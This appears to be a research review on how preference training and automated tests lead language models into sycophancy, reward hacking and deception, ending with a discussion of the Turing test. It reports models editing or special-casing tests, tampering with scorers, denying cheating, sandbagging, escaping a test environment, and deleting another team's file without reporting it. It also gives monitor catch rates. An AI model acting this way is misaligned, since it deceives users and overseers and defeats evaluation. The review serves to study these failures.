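Accuracy scoring gives zero to both a wrong answer and an honest admission of not knowing. Judges who usually miss the error create a worse incentive, because they reward the wrong answer more than the admission. The model can also raise its score by making its errors harder to spot, without being right more often.

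Hiring more judges helps only if each is usually right. If five independent judges each have a 70% chance of missing an error, a majority will choose the wrong answer 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, a majority will choose it 32% of the time.

### Preferences for agreeable answers

The classic study of sycophancy, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

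To find out whether human judgments encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 label how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

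The team then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable response still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeable responses had an advantage, since each was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Human judges also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

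Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses reduced two of the three kinds measured. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. They prove that optimisation increases agreement with a false belief only if agreeable responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward responses, which varies from prompt to prompt. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring response from increasingly large samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

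### Wrong answers that convince more people

Flattery works on a user who already holds a false belief. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training also makes errors more convincing to judges who are trying to find them. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. The team gave 35 people three minutes to check each answer, and gave 10 programming students ten minutes to check each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

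The team tried two reward models on the passages, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded any that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate a hurried human tester.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
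| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The model had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models with the same method but a different criterion, true correctness. Correctness rose, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the original rewards. This comparison favours the structural explanation.

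However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the code. It cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward models never saw the passages. A model trained this way has little to learn except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

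They then gave the full passages to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the passages accounts for most of the improvement. They tested only the Chatbot Arena reward and did not repeat the human study.

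Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They had deliberately withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate judges who have no time to check long sources, and they consider shortened inputs common outside the richest laboratories. Withholding the passages is a reasonable way to model hurried oversight, but that doesn't justify training a language model on questions it cannot answer. The original paper had also presented its setup as standard practice.

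The programming result has held up better. The software cut off about a third of the problems, and its limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The passage experiments are better evidence about judges who cannot check the truth than about preference training in general.

### Selling to customers and audiences

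In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simulated shop to separate ignorance from indifference to the truth, because a seller often knows something the customer doesn't. Their title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The researchers gave Llama 3 8B the product details, and a user asked for a particular feature. The table shows how often the model claimed that the cheapest product had that feature, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

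| Information given to the model | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the last row, the model had the right answer in its prompt, so missing knowledge cannot explain the false claims. In the middle row, the model had to invent the feature, and that hallucination also earns approval.

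To check whether training had merely confused the model, Liang and colleagues separately estimated the probability it gave to each claim. They define a *Bullshit Index*,

BI = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|.

An index of 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs exactly, or reverse them exactly, as a consistent liar's would. An index of 1 means that its claims and beliefs are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The model still had much of the relevant information, but its claims depended less on that information.

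Evaluators now gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48%. *Paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements, also became more common, and its estimated harm to users' purchasing decisions nearly doubled.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of competition. They had two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between competing messages, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. Harmful content such as misrepresentation or disinformation increased in nine of ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to be truthful.

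The relative increases are large, but the rates are low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In Llama's posts it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, while its audience grew. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4% under one training method that hardly improved its sales, so winning customers cannot have depended much on deceiving them. El and Zou confirmed part of the simulation with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. Approval can therefore reward deception, but how much depends on whether a false claim wins more approval than a true one. In Liang's shop, the false claim usually won more approval, since the ideal product was cheap and had everything the user wanted.

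### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

If sycophancy came only from preference training, base models would not be sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from base model to release. They measured the margin by which each model favoured its own answer over a rival answer, and how much a user's suggestion reduced that margin. The answer changes only if the suggestion removes the whole margin, so a model may resist because it gives the user little weight, or only because it was very sure to begin with.

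Researchers found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The first is deference to claims in the prompt. Every base model gave weight to such claims, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. This deference comes from pretraining and is often sensible. The second kind, abandoning an answer when the user objects, comes mostly from post-training. When a user expressed doubt without giving a reason, base models dropped no more than about 20% of their correct answers at most levels of certainty, and almost none of their most certain ones. Released models dropped more than half of their least certain correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

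Preference training is not always responsible for sycophancy. In the Tülu 3 family, the model was most sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training with DPO then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, sycophancy grew at every stage. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so the rates may not apply to the leading chatbots.

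Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found that sycophancy can arise without any judge rewarding it. During DPO, the rate at which OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user rose from 12% to 32%. Yet the training data contained no clear examples of this behaviour, and only 4% of it was multi-turn conversations.

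The cause was the choice of models used to write the data. For about half the pairs, the developers had labelled responses from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than responses from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model wrote better responses but was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users. OLMo learned the differences between the two models, including one that was not visible in any particular pair. Training on these pairs alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's responses counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

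This is good evidence for the accident explanation. The labels are a criterion, since they determine which response earns credit, but they were meant to reward quality and happened to reward a habit as well. This also explains why developers may struggle to remove the problem by deleting bad examples. Blank and colleagues tried removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs, with little effect.

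A single sycophancy score may hide such differences in origin. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds of sycophancy. A classifier that read only the responses identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the three kinds were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity from the fourteenth layer on. A correction aimed at one kind may therefore not fix another. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that existing studies don't measure whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Researchers can easily count changed answers, but some users may see such a change as reasonable deference.

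### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

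OpenAI explained on 2 May that the update had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users can also favour agreeable responses. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

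The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

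User approval thus influenced both the training and the decision to release the model. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to catch one that has learned to please them too much. The structural explanation fits this part of the case well. But OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up reward, and it also describes an ordinary engineering failure in which several changes, tested separately, interacted badly. The company could undo those changes within days, without waiting for the rest of the field to change its measures.

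### A bad criterion or a faulty reward model

Defenders of the structural explanation can argue that even a perfect reward model would not solve the problem. If judges prefer flattery, a reward model that predicts their choices exactly will reward flattery, and better optimisation will produce more of it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reflects people's preferences more than any failure to learn them. The shop and programming experiments extend the argument from flattery to errors that judges cannot see. They also fit the prediction from the comparison with Turing's judge that models mislead less when graders check facts than when they go by impressions.

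A good reply to the accident explanation is that developers build reward models and can fix them. Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful responses to the conversation it was scoring. Chandna's group let the reward model see the source text. For Tülu 3, Blank and colleagues found that training on the official preference data slightly reduced sycophancy, while replacing the responses in that data with ones from the large and tiny Qwen models more than doubled sycophancy. The prompts and the training algorithm were the same, so a team that chooses its data well can use preference training without making its model more sycophantic.

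Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct repair, which is to subtract a penalty whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA,

where A is 1 if the response agrees and 0 if it doesn't. They calculate the smallest λ that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The developer needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and the language model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Even a perfect correction would only return the model to its starting level, so the deference that Yao and colleagues found in base models would remain.

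Most of these repairs change what gets rewarded, so they support the structural account of the cause, but they also show that a single developer can often apply the remedy. The OLMo case is closer to a pure accident, because it didn't involve anyone's preference for flattery.

A developer that competes for ratings has a reason not to make the repair, because false claims and high ratings rose together in Liang's shop. Some of the same researchers had tested a way round this in *RLHS* (2025). They showed evaluators a simulation of what would happen after the user followed the advice, and only then asked for a rating. A customer would learn that the camera lacked the feature before judging the assistant that had recommended it. Models trained on these later ratings were significantly more useful than those trained on immediate ones, and satisfaction stayed high. The method is harder to apply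 to advice whose consequences are complicated or take a long time to appear.

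## Automated tests as the measure: cheating and false reports of success

Flattery and persuasive writing do not affect the result of an automated test that runs a model's code and compares the output with the expected output. But such a test covers only the cases its designers thought of, and a model can sometimes pass those cases without doing the task.

### How code can pass its tests without working

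Suppose a delivery company asks a model for a program that calculates the shortest route through any list of addresses. The company supplies three *unit tests*, which are short programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right output for a particular input. Each test contains a list of addresses and the length of the shortest route through them. The three lengths are 41, 58 and 73 kilometres. The model can't find a general method, so it writes a program that recognises the three lists and returns the expected length for each. The program passes every test but fails on the first real delivery round.

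This is reward hacking. NIST, the US government's standards agency, says developers have encountered it increasingly often as they use reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development. Evaluators of finished models have to worry about the same loopholes, which a model may already have learned to exploit during training.

Whether the model has also deceived anyone depends on what it reports. If it tells the company that the program handles only the three test cases, it misleads nobody, even though its score is still perfect. If it reports that the route finder works, the claim is false, and the model had evidence of that because it wrote the stored answers itself. If a model made the same claim about a general method with a bug it hadn't noticed, that would be an ordinary mistake.

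The tests give full marks to a working program and to a fake that passes them, and none to a model that admits it could not solve the problem. Whether training rewards cheating more than honest attempts depends on how often each passes. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming problem that a model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of faking successfully. If a pass earns one point, an honest attempt earns 0.1 points on average and a fake earns 0.5. The model can learn to cheat without calculating these averages, because if it happens to try a fake that works, the training algorithm makes similar attempts more likely.

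A penalty can reverse the incentive. If training deducted *c* points for every fake that failed, faking would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.5*c* points, and an honest attempt would be better once *c* exceeded 0.8. On an easier problem that the model solved 60% of the time, an honest attempt would score higher on average even without a penalty. Cheating should therefore be most common where tasks are hard for the model and checks are weak.

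### Tests that no honest program can pass

Cheating is hard to measure from scores because a successful cheat and a real solution receive the same score. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and used a language model to change the tests so that they contradicted the written task.

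In the *one-off* version, a single expected value is wrong. For example, one task is to write a function that counts certain integers, and the altered test requires 3 where the correct count is 2. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require both the correct value and a wrong one. Under the standard instructions, the model must follow the written task and not write code just to get past a faulty test. Any pass implies that the model broke the specification, so the ideal score is 0%. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues also checked that the known correct repair failed the altered tests, and discarded the few tasks where it passed.

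GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. SWE-bench tasks involve real projects with many files, and the models had more tools for working on them, so these tasks may have been harder and offered more opportunities to cheat. More capable models generally cheated more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

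The simplest method was to edit the tests, which the instructions forbade. Some models instead wrote code that recognised a particular test, as in the delivery example. Others wrote a function that counted how often it had run and gave a different answer the second time, which can satisfy two contradictory tests. The fourth method was to return an object programmed to count as equal to anything. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

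Small changes to the set-up had large effects on GPT-5.

| Change to the set-up | Conflicting tasks from | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Tell the model to stop and explain if a test is faulty | LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% |
| Give a similar instruction | SWE-bench | 66% → 54% |
| Also let the model end the task by asking for human help | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% |

None of these changes altered what counted as a pass. A model that stops and asks for help passes no tests, so one that had learned only to maximise passes would ignore the option to do so. Some of GPT-5's cheating may therefore have come from misjudging what the user wanted. The loosest instructions told models to "pass all tests", which makes cheating look almost reasonable, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time on LiveCodeBench without that phrase. Telling them what to do instead of cheating reduced it.

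The remedies worked less well for other models. Even with the strictest instructions, o3 cheated on 33% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. Letting models ask for help cut o3's cheating rate on SWE-bench from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### Making the tests harder to cheat

Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. A model that can't see the tests can't use them to find errors in its code, as programmers normally do. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests, but it did not stop models from writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer.

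Feedback has a similar drawback. Averaged over the models, allowing several attempts raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Zhong and colleagues also used language models to detect the cheating afterwards. These monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, whose tasks are closer to real work.

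In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark designers should treat cheating as a security problem from the start. They studied past incidents, found eight recurring kinds of flaw, and turned them into a checklist. In their view, leading models exploit such flaws spontaneously, without having been overfitted to the benchmark.

A secure benchmark gives a more accurate score, but it doesn't remove a model's tendency to cheat. The tests in a customer's own software project are usually visible, editable and incomplete, so a model that could not cheat on the benchmark may cheat there. Secure tests change the model only if developers also use them in training.

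### Cheating on tasks that models could have solved

An impossible task is an extreme case because no model can succeed at it honestly, but evaluators also find cheating on ordinary tasks. METR, which measures how well models carry out software and research work on their own, describes such cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It had tried its tasks on people and models beforehand to make sure that the instructions were clear and the tasks hard to cheat on. Models from several developers still changed the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of an existing solution. Zhong and colleagues recount that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the function that supplied the time to the scoring program.

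Measured rates of cheating vary with the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from stray information about the task. Among 13 models from four companies, the rate of taking these shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. In each task the model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. All five cheated at least occasionally, for example by searching the web for a published solution or attacking a system outside the exercise. A Chinese news report, 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), gives the rates:

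| Model | Attempts that involved cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The institute had misconfigured one of the tasks, making it impossible. The model kept trying to complete it and eventually ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. The case resembles ImpossibleBench, except that the task was impossible by accident.

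Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the institute then asked the models whether they had cheated, most would not admit it. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case either. The institute cautioned that cheating doesn't imply a human-like intention to deceive. Park and colleagues' definition of deception doesn't require intention, and it would cover a false denial that regularly protects an undeserved score.

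Some of these denials may still be sincere. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. Thaman takes this to mean that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A model that has classed a web search as ordinary research might deny cheating without contradicting its own standard. To distinguish a sincere denial from a lie, researchers would need a comparison like MASK's, between the model's denial and its answer to a neutral question about whether such a search breaks the rules.

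In the most serious known incident, also in July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer.

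### The December 2026 results

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Its reward-hacking benchmark tests 20 models in 25 scenarios each, with repeated runs. The reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
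| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Headlines that these companies' agents cheat "far less" compare them with rivals, not with their own earlier models. In the table's one direct comparison between generations, Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The size of that fall is uncertain, because Gray Swan's margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 4 models also cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though they may differ from it in ways other than age.

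GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's scenarios isn't comparable to GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench, so the two scores don't show that OpenAI has nearly solved the problem. Gray Swan's scenarios, unlike ImpossibleBench's, are ordinary tasks that an agent can complete honestly. They also cover more than fooling a scorer. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software components deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The deletion was reckless and not reporting it may mislead, but no faulty unit test was involved.

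Faisal reports no explanation from OpenAI or Anthropic for their low rates. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so the companies probably didn't train on these scenarios. Whatever reduced the cheating probably carried over from other training. Better tests could have contributed if the companies closed loopholes in their training tasks so that cheating no longer earned rewards. Penalties for detected cheating or different training instructions could have had the same effect, and the published rates can't show which of these reduced the cheating. Based on five earlier models, the UK institute believed that cheating depends largely on training techniques, including those meant to make models behave well, and not on ability alone.

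The range from 0.8% to 62.8% weakens the idea that competition on coding benchmarks forces every developer to produce models that cheat. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### What else a model learns when cheating pays

A reward for passing tests can explain why a model cheats on them, but it is less clear why the model would then misbehave elsewhere. In the Anthropic experiment that Amodei describes, Claude misbehaved elsewhere when its instructions forbade cheating but not when they invited it.

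Cheating earned the same reward in both cases, but it may have taught the model different things. When the instructions forbid cheating, rewarding it also rewards disobedience and may strengthen disobedience in general, whereas a model invited to cheat is doing as it was told. Amodei's explanation, that the model had come to see itself as a bad person, is a more psychological version of this idea.

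This lets developers limit the damage from loopholes they haven't found, but it doesn't close them. A model trained with permission to cheat could still give the delivery company a program that returns 41, 58 or 73, and only a better check or a penalty would fix that.

Later experiments suggest that cheating spreads in this way, but not equally in every model. According to Faisal's summary, further research published by Anthropic in August 2026 showed that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. The forum post *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned from examples of fairly harmless cheating and then also cheated when it required doing serious harm. It tentatively concludes that training had strengthened a general tendency, not just the particular tricks in the examples.

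*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports that it was harder than expected to get models to cheat at all. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. It suspects that the model it chose first, Qwen 3, tends not to carry cheating over from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. If loopholes and rewards were enough to make a model cheat across problems, the two families should have responded alike, so something in their earlier training or in the networks themselves must have made the difference.

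Cheating can also spread among agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes groups of agents, built on six leading models, that worked on shared problems and could see their teammates' submissions. Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no submissions to look at, 70% of these agents still cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier cheat.

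An agent can infer from the label "accepted" that a cheat earns credit, so this part of the result could still reflect the scoring rule. Vaid tested that by changing only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, but most also copied one marked as rejected. An agent responding only to what the scorer rewarded would have avoided the rejected cheat. Having an example to imitate evidently mattered too, and pretraining teaches models to imitate.

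*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) points out that models have also deceived in experiments where no reward signal favoured misleading anyone. Removing every loophole from the tests would therefore not guarantee an honest model.

### Rewarding an honest report separately

The UK institute asked its models whether they had cheated and often got a false answer. OpenAI has tried training a model to answer that question truthfully. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a second output, a *confession*, which the model writes after its main answer when asked to. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its main answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed them, and notes any uncertainties.

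A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession does not affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps the reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it. If honesty were instead one term in the ordinary reward, a gain in apparent correctness or user approval could outweigh the penalty for dishonesty.

Barak and colleagues, who worked on the method, don't assume that the confession's judge is hard to fool. In the earlier example, the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of faking a solution. If a false denial would also fool the confession's judge half the time, an honest admission is the better choice as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, even though the problem was hard to solve, because the model can point to the line of code that returns the stored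 answers.

OpenAI tested this reasoning by deliberately using a weak judge for both outputs. In one task, the model had to write a letter in the voice of a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to print "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length. The first two sentences in OpenAI's example have 11 and 19 words. During training, the judge became worse at detecting such failures in the main answers. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

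This is good evidence that the reward shapes whether a model is honest about its work. The same network, with the same pretraining, learned both to mislead and to admit it, depending on which the reward favored. The comparison isn't perfect because, as Barak and colleagues stress, writing the confession is also an easier task.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, not just of those in which the model misbehaved. If it had misbehaved in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those.

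A follow-up analysis compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model already reported this correctly most of the time. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to report that it had failed an objective. An exception was *sandbagging*, or doing badly on purpose. On that test, the model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason, which was to avoid a rule against releasing models with high scores.

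Most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The method therefore works better for deception than for hallucination. A model can report that it typed in three stored distances, but it may be unaware of any error to report if it invented a birthday because a name seemed familiar.

Confessions also don't prevent cheating, since the incentive to fake the main answer remains. OpenAI presents them as a monitoring tool, tested so far only on a small scale. Using confessions to punish cheating during training might restore the reason to lie that the separate reward was meant to remove. Barak and colleagues also expect that, because the format is fixed, a model may answer honestly about the instructions it was asked to check but leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

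## Whether the Turing test made deception part of the definition of intelligence

Developers can replace scoring rules such as preference votes and unit tests. Porcino traces the problem further back, to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for deciding whether a machine can think. If Porcino is right, AI researchers have counted fooling a judge as intelligence from the beginning, and a new scoring rule would not fix the main problem.

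### The game Turing described

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another sends them typed questions to find out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he might describe a woman's haircut with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth.

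Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part as when the game is played between a man and a woman. He replaces the question "Can machines think?", which he considers too meaningless to discuss, with this one. He predicts that in about fifty years computers will play so well that an average interrogator will have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes.

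Eight pages after introducing the game, Turing describes it again, this time with a man in the woman's role. He doesn't say whether the machine is still pretending to be a woman or just pretending to be human, and philosophers disagree about how to interpret this.

Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's Two Tests For Intelligence*, finds two tests in Turing's paper. In the original, a man and a machine each try to pass as a woman, and the machine does well if it succeeds as often as the man. In the version now called the Turing test, the machine pretends to be human, while its human rival doesn't have to pretend. Sterrett prefers the original because the man also has to suppress his habitual responses and work out how someone else would answer, which takes resourcefulness. The machine can also outscore him. Sterrett later complained that other writers had mistaken this argument for a historical claim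 about what Turing meant.

Proudfoot (2020), *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, presents the rival reading, in which the game between the man and the woman only sets the pass mark. The machine imitates a human being, and it does well if it fools its interrogator at least as often as the man fools his. Proudfoot also argues that the test measures the interrogator's response, not the machine's behaviour. Turing had called intelligence an "emotional concept" in a 1948 report and written that whether we see it in something depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. On this view, a machine thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the game, much as an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions.

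Choosing between these readings makes little difference to Porcino's argument. As Pantsar (2025) notes in *Intelligence is not deception*, Sterrett and Proudfoot agree that impersonation is essential to the test. Proudfoot's reading suits Porcino slightly better because it makes the judge's reaction part of what intelligence is.

### The argument in steps

In Porcino's account, a machine can't win the game by having the right facts. It has to anticipate what would convince the examiner, and nobody is testing whether it is truthful. Porcino thinks training on human ratings repeats this arrangement, so that gaming benchmarks, reward hacking and bluffing all become rational. The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

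1. In Turing's test, a machine shows intelligence by deceiving a judge.
2. AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from that test.
3. Training and benchmarks therefore reward models for the impression they make on a judge.
4. A system trained to make an impression will deceive whenever deception makes a better one.
5. Hallucination and sycophancy therefore follow from the field's definition of intelligence.

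Liang's shop experiment has shown that rewarding impressions can produce deception under some conditions. The argument is weaker in its history and in its inference from Turing's judge to present-day scoring.

### Whether the game rewards deception

Some of Turing's text supports Porcino. An interrogator could unmask a machine by setting it arithmetic problems, because its answers would be too accurate. Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator. In his sample dialogue, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives 105,621, which is wrong by 100. *Learning to Play* (2026) still describes the test as requiring deception and discouraging highly intelligent behaviour.

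Pantsar objects that deception is a poor sign of intelligence. Many birds pretend to be injured to distract predators, but biologists usually regard this as instinct. A machine could also be intelligent in other ways without being able to impersonate anyone. Pantsar's main example of what the Turing test encourages is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that in 2014 persuaded 33% of its interrogators that it was human by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. Interrogators could attribute its odd answers to the boy's age and imperfect English.

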